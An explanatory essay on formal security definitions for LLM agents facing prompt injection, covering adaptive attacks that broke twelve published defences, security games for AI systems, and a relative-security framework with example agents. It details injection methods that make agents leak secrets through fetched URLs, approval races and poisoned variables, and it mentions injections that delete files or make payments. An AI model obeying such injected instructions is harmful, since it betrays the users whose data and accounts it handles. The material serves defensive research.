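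Nobody can search over all texts either, so researchers use a benchmark instead. According to Villa and colleagues, the most common measure of attack success is the percentage of prompts in a benchmark that contributed to a harmful response. That percentage can be far below the attack strength in the definition. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 injected texts work every time and the rest never work, the success rate is 1%, but the attack strength is 1 (100%) because an attacker can send one of the ten. Damianakis and Psounis found a similar pattern in the records of two public hacking contests, where only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

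A measured rate is therefore only a lower bound on the highest possible rate. Testing more texts can raise the highest rate found so far but cannot lower it, and however many texts fail, the next one may succeed. Even the lower bound is reliable only if the judge doesn't mistake harmless replies for successes and there are enough runs to rule out luck.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The gap between the two numbers can be very large. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers' programs repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and kept the best candidates. In one version, the attacker was a language model trained on its own successes. In another,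 a language model rewrote promising candidates over many generations. The researchers also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it handled their text.

| Approach | Defence | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
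| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate model that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A check the attacker supposedly does not know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defend against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% against the first two defences in the table, using the fixed attacks of a standard benchmark. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark.

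The rates in the table are lower bounds. Human contestants and the search program both attacked a selected set of scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Researchers who had relied on the program alone would have concluded that almost a third of the scenarios were safe.

Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is better than the others. They also deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget, because they believed a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The results show that the defences fail, but give little indication of how much computing power a typical criminal would need. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that stops careless attackers still has some value, but it does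 not provide the guarantee that people tend to infer from a 1% attack success rate.

Later work has found that benchmarks can also understate the danger by fixing the attacker's objective, as PIAtlas's definition does. Real attackers can choose an objective that is easier to reach. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an assistant writing an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. Injected text might tell it to drop the task and print "HACKED", or to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. A model may well reject the first instruction and accept the second, because the altered announcement still looks like what the user wanted.

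Gong and colleagues tested seven language models, with three attempts per task and no adaptation to the model. For every model, attacks had a higher overall success rate when their objective was close to the legitimate answer than when it was fixed. Against the largest model trained with Meta-SecAlign, one of the twelve defences above, attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks when the objective was fixed, 18.4% when the attacker wanted a harmful variation on the right answer, and 36.7% when the attacker wanted an incorrect answer. A fuller definition of attack strength would take the highest value over objectives as well as texts, which would make an exhaustive test even less feasible. Combining existing benchmarks would also leave some kinds of attack untested. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine benchmarks by nine properties, such as whether the user can see the injected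 text, and found that 13% of the possible pairings of categories never occurred.

### What can still be specified

Better tests would help with some of this, but Rando and colleagues think the difficulty is more basic. In the image problem, the attacker's goal was a wrong label, the limit was a number such as 8 levels per colour value, and the score was accuracy. They argue that none of these is fixed for language models. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and even people without special training struggle to judge whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

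Definitions of jailbreak security also lack a limit on the attacker. An image classifier should change its answer if someone replaces the cat with a dog, so the definition has to specify which changes should not affect the label. A jailbreak policy forbids certain outputs whatever the input, so every possible prompt counts as a potential attack, even a request to repeat harmful text the user has just typed in, which reveals nothing. Researchers have worked on the image problem for a decade without solving it, and Rando and colleagues see no reason to expect faster progress on problems that are harder even to state.

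Their other examples show a precise question becoming vague. "Unlearning" originally meant removing the influence of one training example, so that the model would be indistinguishable from one trained without it. This definition is complete, and exact methods exist that satisfy it. For language models, people now use the word to mean removing all of a model's knowledge of a subject, such as biological weapons, while keeping its knowledge of biology, but no one has defined the boundary between the two.

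Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks should be the easier problem, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs and never has to decide when they would be appropriate. They reply that an attacker can split a dangerous question into innocent ones and combine the answers. The reply is strong when the policy concerns knowledge, because no single answer has to contain anything forbidden. It is weaker when the policy concerns an action, since an agent either transfers the money or does not.

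They recommend studying narrow, formal problems, much as the distance ball was a narrow version of image security. Researchers could, for example, let the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length or make only limited changes to a sentence. They argue that if researchers cannot solve these problems, there is little hope for the general case. The history of the distance ball suggests also requiring, as Gilmer and colleagues do, that a narrow problem studied for security correspond to something a real attacker would do. Fixing the prefix length makes the problem tractable but does not limit Alice's attacker, who can write an email of any length.

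A narrow property taken from an actual policy works better. For Alice, the property could be that no text in her mail makes her account number more likely to reach a stranger. Testers can plant a made-up number and search for it, including in encoded forms, in everything that leaves the system, without needing a theory of harm. They would have to search more than the model's replies, because Alice's number leaked only when another component fetched the attacker's address.

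## Security games for a whole AI system

A security definition for Alice's whole assistant has to cover the model's training, everything the model reads, and what the surrounding software does with its output. Villa and colleagues try to fit all of this into one security game. They call the object under test an AIOracle and intend it to cover chatbots, classifiers and agents. They want shared definitions partly because several groups have proposed permission systems for agents, which are hard to compare without them.

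### Training, inference and the predicate φ

An AIOracle works in two phases, learning and inference. Learning takes place in rounds, such as pre-training on general text followed by fine-tuning. In round i, one algorithm draws a corpus from a set called the source, and another uses that corpus to update the model:

corpusᵢ ← GENERATE_DATAᵢ(source)

modelᵢ ← LEARNᵢ(modelᵢ₋₁, corpusᵢ)

The source stands for all the data that exists. Dividing the training into rounds makes it possible to specify which stage an attacker has reached. After the last round, the model answers requests:

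result ← INFER(prompt, context, model)

The prompt is the user's request. The context is whatever else the application supplies, including the developer's standing instructions, retrieved documents and tool output. The result is either a chatbot's reply or an agent's code for the surrounding software to run.

A predicate φ then scores the outcome. Its value, φ(prompt, context, result), is 1 if the result is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. Each application has its own φ, and users, developers and regulators may disagree about what it should be.

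Villa and colleagues give an example much like Alice's, in which a user asks for a summary of unread emails. The model first outputs a short program that fetches the emails, puts them into a new prompt, calls the model again and shows the user the answer. φ accepts this program because it does what the user asked. The model's second output is the summary, which φ should accept only if the model has not treated anything in the emails as an instruction.

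φ sees only the prompt, the context and the result, so the effects of tools and deployment count only if φ takes them into account. Suppose a summary contains an image address with Alice's account number in it. If her mail program loads images, φ must reject the summary, but if the program shows only plain text, the same summary is harmless. Whoever writes φ therefore has to know how the rest of the system behaves.

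Villa and colleagues also claim that all confidentiality problems reduce to ensuring that results satisfy φ. That seems too strong, because φ is checked on one result at a time, whereas noninterference compares runs. As with the program that may display any digit, a φ that accepts every digit accepts an assistant that always displays the secret one. If φ rejects only the secret digit, an assistant that picks at random from the other nine always satisfies it, but anyone who watches long enough can work out the secret from the digit that never appears.

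### Completeness and the attacker's advantage

The completeness game measures how well the system works when nobody interferes with it. The game trains the model. An algorithm B, which can read the source but not the model, chooses a prompt and a context. The model produces a result, and the game returns the value of φ. An AIOracle is p-complete if the game returns 1 with probability at least p for every efficient B.

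In the security game, an attacker replaces B and wins if φ rejects the result. The attacker always chooses the prompt, and may have any combination of four further powers:

| Power | What the attacker can do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| see_model | Read the model after a given round of training | Anyone, if the developer publishes the model |
| inject_learn | Replace the corpus in a given round | Someone who plants pages for developers to collect |
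| inject_infer | Choose the context | Someone who writes to Alice |
| black_box | Query the finished model before attacking | Any customer |

The attacker's advantage is the amount by which the failure rate under attack exceeds the rate that completeness already allows:

Adv(A) = Pr[φ rejects the result] − (1 − p)

The system is secure to level ε if no efficient attacker with the stated powers has an advantage above ε.

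Suppose an assistant gives acceptable results for 98% of ordinary requests, so its failure rate without an attacker, 1 − p, is 0.02. An attacker who makes it fail 30% of the time has an advantage of 0.28. If the same attacker also makes a worse assistant fail 30% of the time, but that assistant already fails 20% of the time without an attacker, the advantage is only 0.10. The worse assistant looks more secure because the advantage counts only the additional failures. An assistant that never returns anything has p = 0, and no attacker can have a positive advantage against it. We therefore need both p and ε. Under attack, an assistant fails at most 1 − p + ε of the time, which is 30% for both assistants here.

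This example assumes that B sends ordinary requests, but the formal definition covers every efficient B, including one that puts a prompt injection in the context. Villa and colleagues note that the completeness game corresponds to a security game in which the attacker has only the power inject_infer. An attacker who can only write to Alice therefore never has a positive advantage. If such an attacker succeeds 30% of the time, the assistant is at most 70% complete, and the attack counts as poor quality instead of poor security. The total failure rate is still right, but for this very common attack the two games no longer separate accidents from attacks. Restricting B to ordinary requests and ordinary mail would restore the separation, but it would require a definition of "ordinary".

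Attacks on training raise another difficulty. An attacker who controls the corpus can teach the model that elephants fly and then ask it whether they do. Villa and colleagues regard this as a trivial win. They exclude such wins with a second predicate, ψ, which is evaluated on the record of the game and has no effect if the attacker leaves the training alone. But they also describe an attacker who adds bomb-making instructions to web pages about a Swiss dish, so that the trained model gives those instructions to people who ask for the recipe. In both cases, the attacker changes the corpus and the model repeats what it learned, yet ψ has to exclude the first attack and count the second as a win. They specify only what information ψ should depend on.

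### A model that proposes and a model that filters

Villa and colleagues' main theorem concerns a system built from two models, which they call the creative AIOracle and the boring AIOracle. The creative AIOracle proposes a result. The boring AIOracle reads the prompt, the context and the proposal, then accepts or rejects the proposal. The system returns the proposal if it is accepted and an empty result otherwise. The creative AIOracle handles one part of φ, such as usefulness, and the boring AIOracle handles another, such as harmlessness. According to the theorem, if both models are complete and secure for their own parts, the combined system is complete and secure for the whole of φ.

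The proof adds up the ways to fail. If the proposer is p_C-complete and the filter is p_B-complete, the combined system satisfies

1 − p ≤ (1 − p_C) + (1 − p_B)

If the proposer is 98% complete and the filter is 99% complete, the system should be at least 97% complete, because the shortfalls of 2% and 1% add up to 3%. Failure rates under attack add up in the same way. If an attacker can make the proposer fail at most 10% of the time and the filter at most 5%, the system should fail at most 15% of the time.

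The proof of the sum does not assume that the two models fail independently, so it still holds when one text fools both. But the sum does not account for the filter catching the proposer's mistakes. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) derives a bound that does. If the filter misses at most a fraction r of the forbidden actions that a model proposes, the chance of carrying out such an action is at most r times the chance of proposing one. With rates of 10% and 5%, the bound is 0.5%. However, r has to hold for the actions that the attacker gets the model to propose, and an attacker who finds a text that fools both models can push r close to 1.

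Adding error rates works better in cryptography, where a typical rate might be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the sum of thousands is still close to zero. Errors of a few per cent add up quickly. If an agent needs ten steps and completes each one 97% of the time, adding the error rates guarantees only that it completes the whole task at least 70% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the filter is secure, although the filter reads the same hostile text as the proposer. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat each of the four separate detectors they tested more than 70% of the time. The proof turns an attack on the combined system into an attack on the filter by an attacker who first trains a copy of the proposer. That training counts as efficient under the asymptotic convention, but in practice it means the filter has to resist attackers who could afford to train the proposer, which may be a very expensive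 model.

The proof also has a gap when the filter returns an empty result. Suppose the proposer writes an accurate summary and adds an image whose address contains Alice's account number. The summary is useful, so the proposer has not failed. The filter correctly rejects the output, so it has not failed either. But Alice gets an empty result instead of a useful summary, so the combined system has failed. The proof wrongly assumes that this can happen only if the proposer or the filter fails. If the proposer did this every time, both models could be 100% complete while the system was 0% complete.

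One could define an empty result as useful, but a proposer that never wrote anything would then be perfect. A better repair is to add a third term, h, for how often the proposer's results violate the filter's part of φ:

1 − p ≤ (1 − p_C) + (1 − p_B) + h

Without this term, the filter still provides the narrower guarantee that a harmful result gets through only when the filter makes a mistake. But the attacker can raise h. An email that makes the proposer add the image to every summary stops Alice from getting her summaries, even though it does not reveal the account number.

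The executive summary of Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), which accompanies the paper, comes close to making this point. It stresses that the proposer must cooperate by writing code with enough structure and documentation for the filter to verify. This should reduce unnecessary rejections. Villa and colleagues add that the filter may have to be about as complex as the proposer, in line with an impossibility result by Ball and colleagues.

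Returning empty results can make a system much less useful. *Kairos* (2026) describes an agent monitor that refers doubtful actions to a second language model. When its developers made the monitor refuse all these actions instead, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 85.1% to 42.7% without an attack and from 69.5% to 34.7% under attack. The attack success rate hardly changed, so on this benchmark the second model made the agent more useful but added almost nothing to its security.

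### Whether confidential training data makes a model useless

Villa and colleagues also argue that existing approaches to keeping training data confidential conflict with completeness. They use a game in which the attacker chooses all but one of n training records and two candidates for the last one. A coin flip decides which candidate is included, and the attacker inspects the trained model and guesses which one was used. The advantage, α, is the probability of a correct guess minus 1/2. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, describe this as a worst-case version of membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

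The argument uses a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs. Start with n correctly labelled pictures and swap the labels one at a time, until every cat has the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat". Suppose a model trained on the correct labels recognises a new picture with probability p. The words mean nothing to the training algorithm, so after all the swaps it learns the reversed labels just as well, and the model gives the truly correct label with probability 1 − p. Each swap changes one record, so it can move this probability by at most 2α. Otherwise, an attacker could detect the swap by showing the model a new picture. The n swaps together take the probability from p to 1 − p, which means that 2p − 1 is at most 2nα, or

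p ≤ 1/2 + nα

If α is negligible in the cryptographic sense, the classifier does little better than a coin toss.

Ordinary differential privacy allows much more leakage than that. With 10,000 pictures, the inequality permits 90% accuracy once α reaches 0.00004. A mechanism with ε = 0.1, like the count of smokers, lets an attacker guess correctly up to 52.5% of the time, so α can be as high as 0.025. At that value, more than 600 times larger, the inequality places no limit on accuracy. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) describes ε as typically a small constant such as 0.1, and notes that the definition stops being useful when ε is below 1/n. The cat-and-dog argument therefore rules out cryptographic secrecy for every training record, which is a stronger guarantee than differential privacy gives.

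Experiments support this reading. DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that DP-SGD labels 56.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at ε = 1, where random guessing would score 10%. The paper's own method reaches 82.96% at the same ε, but it protects only the pictures and treats the labels as public, so the cat-and-dog argument, which changes only labels, does not apply to it. The leading models trained without differential privacy reach about 99.4%, so privacy lowers accuracy considerably here, but both private methods still do much better than guessing.

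The argument also depends on the labels having no prior meaning. A model that had already learned from public data what cats look like would not treat "cat" and "dog" as interchangeable.

Villa and colleagues object that differential privacy protects every record, even though most training data is not secret. They suggest removing confidential data before training, training on it separately and restricting who can use the resulting model, or having φ reject results that disclose it. These measures are sensible for a company that knows which of its files are secret, but all three require someone or something to recognise confidential information. Differential privacy doesn't, because it protects every record. Villa and colleagues treat recognising confidential information as another classification problem with its own predicate.

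### A winning condition that nobody can compute

Villa and colleagues state that φ is not implementable. Both games end by evaluating φ, so nobody can run them as written or calculate p or the attacker's advantage. The framework defines what it would mean for Alice's assistant to be secure, but she cannot use it to check whether the assistant is secure.

Cryptographers can usually compute the winning condition. In Goldwasser and Micali's game, a referee encrypts one of two messages and checks whether the attacker guessed which one. Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* classifies assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. For example, one can test the assumption that factoring is hard by publishing the product of two large primes and challenging others to find them. Multiplying the primes they submit shows whether they succeeded, and success would count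 against the assumption. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it bases a claim that is hard to refute on an assumption that is easy to refute. The two-model theorem does not do this when φ covers usefulness and harmlessness, because it assumes that the proposer and the filter are secure, and nobody can compute their predicates either.

Cryptography has exceptions. *Quantum Advantage from One-Way Functions* (2023) considers games in which the referee may need unlimited time, and some well-known assumptions about scrambling programs are of this type. Naor also discusses an assumption for which it is unclear whether an attacker has won. A condition that takes too long to check can still have an exact meaning, whereas "useful" has no exact meaning until someone defines it, and Alice and her employer might define it differently.

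Microsoft's executive summary acknowledges the difficulty. It says that subjective goals such as user satisfaction may need new paradigms in formal reasoning, perhaps in complexity theory, but that formal definitions are still valuable because they isolate the role of each component. The second point has some merit, since the gap over empty results is visible only because the theorem sets separate requirements for the proposer and the filter. The first point proposes a research programme that does not yet help anyone who has to evaluate a product.

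Villa and colleagues also discuss the argument that if harmfulness were computable, the computation could serve as the filter. This is true if the running system can perform the computation, but the referee may have information the system lacks. In the encryption game, that information is which message the referee chose. Similarly, testers who plant a made-up account number know what to search for, while the assistant cannot tell that number from a real one.

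People could also answer the questions that no program can. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines security properties, such as whether an action serves the user's objective, and checks them with "oracle functions". *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) treats a request for human judgement as a query to an oracle, and aims to give users and auditors a short proof that a long computation is consistent with the oracle's answers. Such a proof would show that the system had respected a person's judgement, but not that the judgement was right. People could estimate p by rating a sample of ordinary results. Estimating the attacker's advantage would be much harder, because people may have to judge thousands of attempts from an automated attack.

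A computable φ is possible if the policy is narrow enough. Alpay and Alpay test for three violations: obeying an instruction in a document, revealing another customer's secret, and choosing a forbidden action. Each has a unique marker, and the attacker wins if the marker appears in the output. They measure advantage as the rate of violations with hostile text minus the rate with matched harmless text. This baseline counts only the violation under test, so attacks don't disappear into 1 − p. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the markers miss paraphrased secrets and harmful actions that have no marker.

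Parts of an agent system can also be proved secure in the usual cryptographic way. *SUDP* (2026) presents a protocol for delegating the use of secrets to agents, and proves its guarantees by reduction to standard assumptions about signatures, encryption and hash functions. Each assumption adds a small term to the attacker's advantage, and none requires judging whether the agent's work was useful.

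## Comparing an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

Villa and colleagues need the predicate φ because their definition judges each result by itself. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS (Plan-Then-Execute Relative Security), doesn't need such a predicate or a definition of "useful" or "harmful", because it compares the agent with a second agent that does the same task but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The first agent is insecure if an attacker can use it to distinguish two possible values of the user's data that no attacker could distinguish using the second.

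### The reference agent

Noninterference rejects the calendar assistant because its replies depend on private data. Declassification needs a release policy for each task, and that policy covers what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds to the disclosure. Dongol also finds it imprecise to call an agent insecure whenever its model follows an injected instruction. If a stranger emails the assistant an instruction to send its user's availability and it complies, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

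PlanTERS applies to plan-then-execute agents, in which a trusted planner turns the user's request into a fixed list of commands before the agent reads anything untrusted. This plan can contain branches and loops, such as "if the email is a meeting request, send the calendar". A language model carries out the steps that need one, such as writing a summary. Every tool call and read of untrusted content goes through a reference monitor. In the basic version, an injection makes the model issue a call that is not in the plan, and the content of that call can depend on everything in the agent's memory.

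The reference agent runs the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. To state the criterion, let Sec(r) be the secrets the agent reads during a run r, Act(r) the content the attacker supplies, and Obs(r) what the attacker sees. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

The attacker does the same thing in both runs but sees different results, so the difference must come from private data. The agent is relatively secure if, for all its runs r₁ and r₂,

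r₁ and r₂ leak (s₁, s₂) ⟹ some reference runs v₁ and v₂ leak (s₁, s₂)

Here v₁ must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as r₁, and v₂ must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as r₂. The attacker's content must be the same in v₁ and v₂, but it may differ from the attacker's content in r₁ and r₂.

Alice's assistant, which sent her account number to a stranger, is Dongol's Leaky Summariser example. Suppose her number is 1111 in one run and 2222 in another, and the attacker sends the same hostile email in both. The assistant fetches an address containing 1111 in the first run and 2222 in the second, so the runs leak the pair (1111, 2222). Alice asked only for a summary, so the plan makes no outgoing call, and the attacker sees nothing from the reference agent, whatever the number is. The reference agent cannot reproduce the leak, so the assistant is insecure.

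In Meeting Reply, Alice allows her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email contains no meeting request, but it includes the instruction "send your calendar", and the model follows it. The reference agent sends nothing in reply to that email, but it does send the calendar in reply to a genuine request, so the attacker could use such a request to tell any two calendars apart. Since the definition allows the attacker's email to be replaced with a genuine request, the agent is relatively secure against this injection, even though it did something Alice had not authorised. In Reset Code, the agent also has access to a private reset code, and the injection includes an instruction to send that too. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so sending it is a leak.

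The plan therefore serves as the release policy, so nobody has to write one separately, but the verdict depends on the planner. If the planner produces an overly permissive plan for Alice's request, one that sends her account number to anyone who asks, the reference agent also discloses the number, and the agent being tested passes. Dongol leaves the correctness of the planner out of scope. In CaMeL, a defence with this design, a language model writes the plan.

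### An idea from processor security

Dongol, Griffin and colleagues developed the definition in *Relative Security* (2024) to address a flaw in processors. In speculative execution, a processor saves time by guessing which branch a program will take and starting to execute it. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. Spectre attacks recover secrets from those traces.

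In the journal version, Derrick, Dongol and colleagues (2025) describe one such attack in three phases. The program under attack receives a number x, checks that x is within the length of a list a, and uses the entry a[x] to choose which part of a second list, b, to read. The attacker first sends many valid numbers, which trains the processor to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then sends a number that is too large. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret stored beyond the end of a and loads the corresponding part of b into the cache. The attacker then times how long each part of b takes to read, and the fastest part reveals the secret. A processor that executed the program strictly in order would not have read past the end of a.

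Programs can also leak when executed in order, so Dongol and colleagues look only for leaks that speculation adds. One of their examples reads the first entry, a[0], whenever x passes the check. Suppose the list has two entries and the attacker sends 3. If the processor guesses wrong, it loads a location that depends on a[0], which reveals a[0]. But the attacker could also learn a[0] without speculation by sending 1. An earlier definition by Cheang and colleagues rejects this program because it requires that the same input also cause the leak when the program runs in order. Dongol and colleagues object that an attacker can choose any input. Meeting Reply counts as secure for the same reason.

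### Where to put the fence

Programmers can stop this Spectre attack with a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait until it has determined the correct branch. In an agent, a fence is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw tools. Fenced Summariser is Leaky Summariser with a fence that withdraws the web-fetching tool when the agent reads untrusted content. The model can still try to fetch the attacker's address, but the monitor denies the call, so the attacker sees nothing. Alice still gets her summary because the plan didn't require fetching anything.

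Derrick and colleagues recommend putting processor fences as late as possible, to leave the processor more time to speculate. In the Spectre program, the fence can even come after the processor reads a[x], provided it comes before the read from b that leaves the trace. This advice does not carry over to agents. An injected instruction brings its own leaking call, and the model may make that call at any time after reading the instruction. Dongol shows this with three plans that lock the sending tool at different points:

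| Agent | Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read email, read secret, lock | The model can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle Fence | Read email, lock, read secret | The model can send private data that was already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read email | Secure against every injection that makes a single call |

Middle Fence is a mistake because the agent may still hold data from an earlier session. It is an easy mistake to make because the plan reads the secret only after the lock.

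### Approving a tool or an exact call

An agent that has to answer email cannot give up its sending tool after reading a message, but it can ask Alice for approval instead. In Tool Approval, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply that Alice has approved, and sends it. Her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever the content. The attacker's email contains the instruction "send the private data", and the model obeys it after Alice has approved her reply but before the reply is sent. The monitor allows the injected message, and the attacker gets the data. That message uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's reply.

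A limit on the number of messages has a similar weakness. In Budget Race, the monitor allows one message per run, and the injected message goes out first. Budget First avoids the problem because the plan sends its one permitted message before reading any email.

In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, so the injected message gets through only if the private data equals the approved reply. Suppose the private data is a single word, "yes" or "no", and Alice approves the reply "no". If the private word is "yes", the monitor denies the injected message and the plan sends "no" as usual. If the private word is "no", the injected message matches the approval, so the monitor allows it and then denies the planned message.

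An event-level attacker, in Dongol's terms, sees only the content and order of messages. In both cases, this attacker receives a single "no" and learns nothing about the private word. A step-level attacker also sees when each step happens, so it notices that the message arrived one step early when the private word was "no". The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step. Call Approval is therefore relatively secure at the event level but not at the step level.

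How much the timing reveals depends on the injection. If the injection tells the model to send a twenty-digit account number, the message will almost never match Alice's reply. But the model can compute the message from anything in memory, so an attacker could tell it to send the approved reply if the account number is even, and something else otherwise. Each approved reply would then reveal one fact of the attacker's choice. A real attacker would have to detect the time saved by a single step, which network delays might hide.

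The event-level definition can also miss a leak that does not depend on timing, because it compares two runs only if the same number of calls reaches the attacker between one read and the next. In Allow-List, the monitor lets the agent fetch only a newsletter's web address. An injection could tell the agent to fetch the newsletter if a secret digit is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise, which the monitor would block. An attacker who can see the newsletter being fetched would see one call in the first case and none in the second, and so learn whether the digit is 0. The event-level definition does not compare these two runs, but the step-level definition does and counts the leak.

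### The fence theorem

Many of the verdicts on single examples cover only the attack in the example. The fence theorem is more general. Let F be a set of tools. The theorem has six conditions:

- The monitor withdraws every tool in F when it first allows the agent to read untrusted content.
- No trusted input, such as a later message from Alice, gives any of these tools back.
- Injected instructions call only tools in F.
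- Each injected instruction makes a single call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The content of an injected call may depend on secrets, but the moment when the model obeys may not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The run ends.

Under these conditions, the agent is relatively secure at the event level for every plan, every such schedule, and every way the model might interpret text as an instruction to call a tool in F. A second version covers agents that run forever, provided the model cannot keep obeying injected instructions indefinitely. It is needed because any agent that never finishes would satisfy a definition restricted to finished runs.

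The third condition is hard to meet. If Alice's agent must send replies after reading her mail, F cannot include the sending tool, and the theorem does not cover injections that use it. An agent that handles one request after another also needs its tools restored. Stale Loop leaks because it restores them while the attacker's first email is still in the model's context. Session Loop restores them only at the start of a new session, when the context is empty, so it is secure.

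Dongol derives the fence theorem from a composition theorem, which splits the proof into one part about the agent and one about the monitor. Call the agent tainted once untrusted content has entered its context, and let D be a class of requests that the monitor should block. For the agent, we have to show that it does what the reference agent does, apart from extra requests in D, and that it makes those only when tainted. For the monitor, we have to show that it enters a "deny mode" whenever it allows an untrusted read, stays in that mode at least until a fresh session begins, and silently refuses every request in D without changing its own state. One condition connects the two parts:

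agent is tainted ⟹ monitor is in deny mode

The proof then follows a run step by step. When the agent takes a step from the plan, the reference agent does the same and gets the same answer from the monitor. When the agent makes an injected request, the agent must be tainted, so the monitor is in deny mode and refuses while the reference agent waits. At every point, the attacker has seen the same messages from both agents. For the fence, D consists of all requests to use a tool in F. Because the two parts are separate, one proof about a monitor applies to every plan.

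This argument proves more than relative security requires, because it matches each run of the agent with a reference run in which the attacker sees the same messages. The fence therefore avoids the problem with message counts. Timing can still differ, because a refused request uses a step. A step-level version of the theorem holds for plans whose sequence of steps does not depend on secrets.

The single-call condition excludes some plausible attacks. In Poisoned Variable, the plan reads a secret and an email and then sends the email's text back to its author. The injected instruction makes no call but overwrites the stored email with the secret, which the plan then sends. A fence cannot prevent this because the plan needs the sending tool. Another version of the theorem allows injected programs of any length if they run in a sandbox that discards their writes, and if the fence blocks their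 reads as well as their calls. A model that writes text for the plan to send can cause a similar leak without any tools. In Untagged Dual LLM, the model quotes Alice's private notes in a reply.

### Checking 25 agents by machine

Dongol formalised the theory and the verdicts on 25 example agents in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The formalisation is about 31,600 lines long and builds on existing libraries, including *Relative Security*, which accompanies the 2024 processor paper. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with the help of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Isabelle checked every step of every proof, but it cannot check whether a definition captures the intended idea, so Dongol compared each definition and theorem with its counterpart in the paper.

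Ten of the agents are secure, although often only against the attack in the example, and nine leak. Each leak comes with a test that people could try on a real agent, consisting of two secrets, an attacker's message and the difference the attacker should see. The verdict on the other six depends on the threat model:

| Agent | Secure if | Leaks if |
|---|---|---|
| Call Approval | The attacker sees only messages | The attacker also sees timing |
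| Tagged Dual LLM | Refused requests stay hidden | The attacker sees what a refused request contained |
| Permission Probe | Refusals stay hidden | The attacker sees which tool the monitor refused |
| Conditional Fetch | The attacker cannot see which pages the agent reads | The attacker runs the servers for those pages |
| Poisoned Variable | A sandbox discards what the injection writes | The changes persist |
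| Spotlit Summariser | The model ignores instructions in marked text | The model obeys them anyway |

Spotlit Summariser uses spotlighting, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. For any marking that preserves the text's content, some possible model reacts to the marked text exactly as Leaky Summariser's model reacts to the original. The defence therefore works only if the real model does not react this way, which these proofs cannot establish.

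### What a secure agent may still do

The comparison cannot detect a loss of usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities. A monitor that denies every call therefore passes the test, and so does a fence that stops Alice's agent from sending replies she wants.

A relatively secure agent may also reveal far more in one run than its reference. Suppose the plan reads one guess at Alice's PIN from the attacker and replies "right" or "wrong", while an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. An attacker can use the reference agent to distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them. The injected disclosure therefore counts as relatively secure, even though an attacker limited to the reference agent might need thousands of attempts to find the PIN. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which the attacker's input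 to the reference agent cannot depend on the secrets. The PIN example is not secure under this version, but the fence theorem still holds.

Removing a permission can even make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan sends a secret to the attacker by design, and an injection also makes the agent fetch an address containing the secret. The agent counts as secure because the reference agent leaks the same secret. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool, the reference agent no longer leaks the secret, but the injected fetch still does. The agent now counts as insecure, although the attacker learns no more than before. The criterion measures only what an injection adds, so a user who wants to limit total disclosure needs a separate bound. Proving that bound for the reference agent is enough, because any relatively secure agent then satisfies it too.

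The framework does not cover hijacking that leaks no data. An injection that makes the agent delete Alice's files or pay a stranger might reveal nothing about her data, so an agent that obeys it could still be relatively secure. The framework also excludes tools whose answers depend on the request. For example, an attacker who runs a search engine can read the agent's query before choosing the reply.

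The theorems also depend on how the software is built. They require a trusted interpreter for the plan and a monitor that controls every tool call and every untrusted read. Refusals must have no visible effect, and displaying a summary must not load an image from the attacker's server. A fresh session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, including any long-term memory. Attackers must be unable to write to sources the agent treats as trusted, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders cannot be a trusted source.

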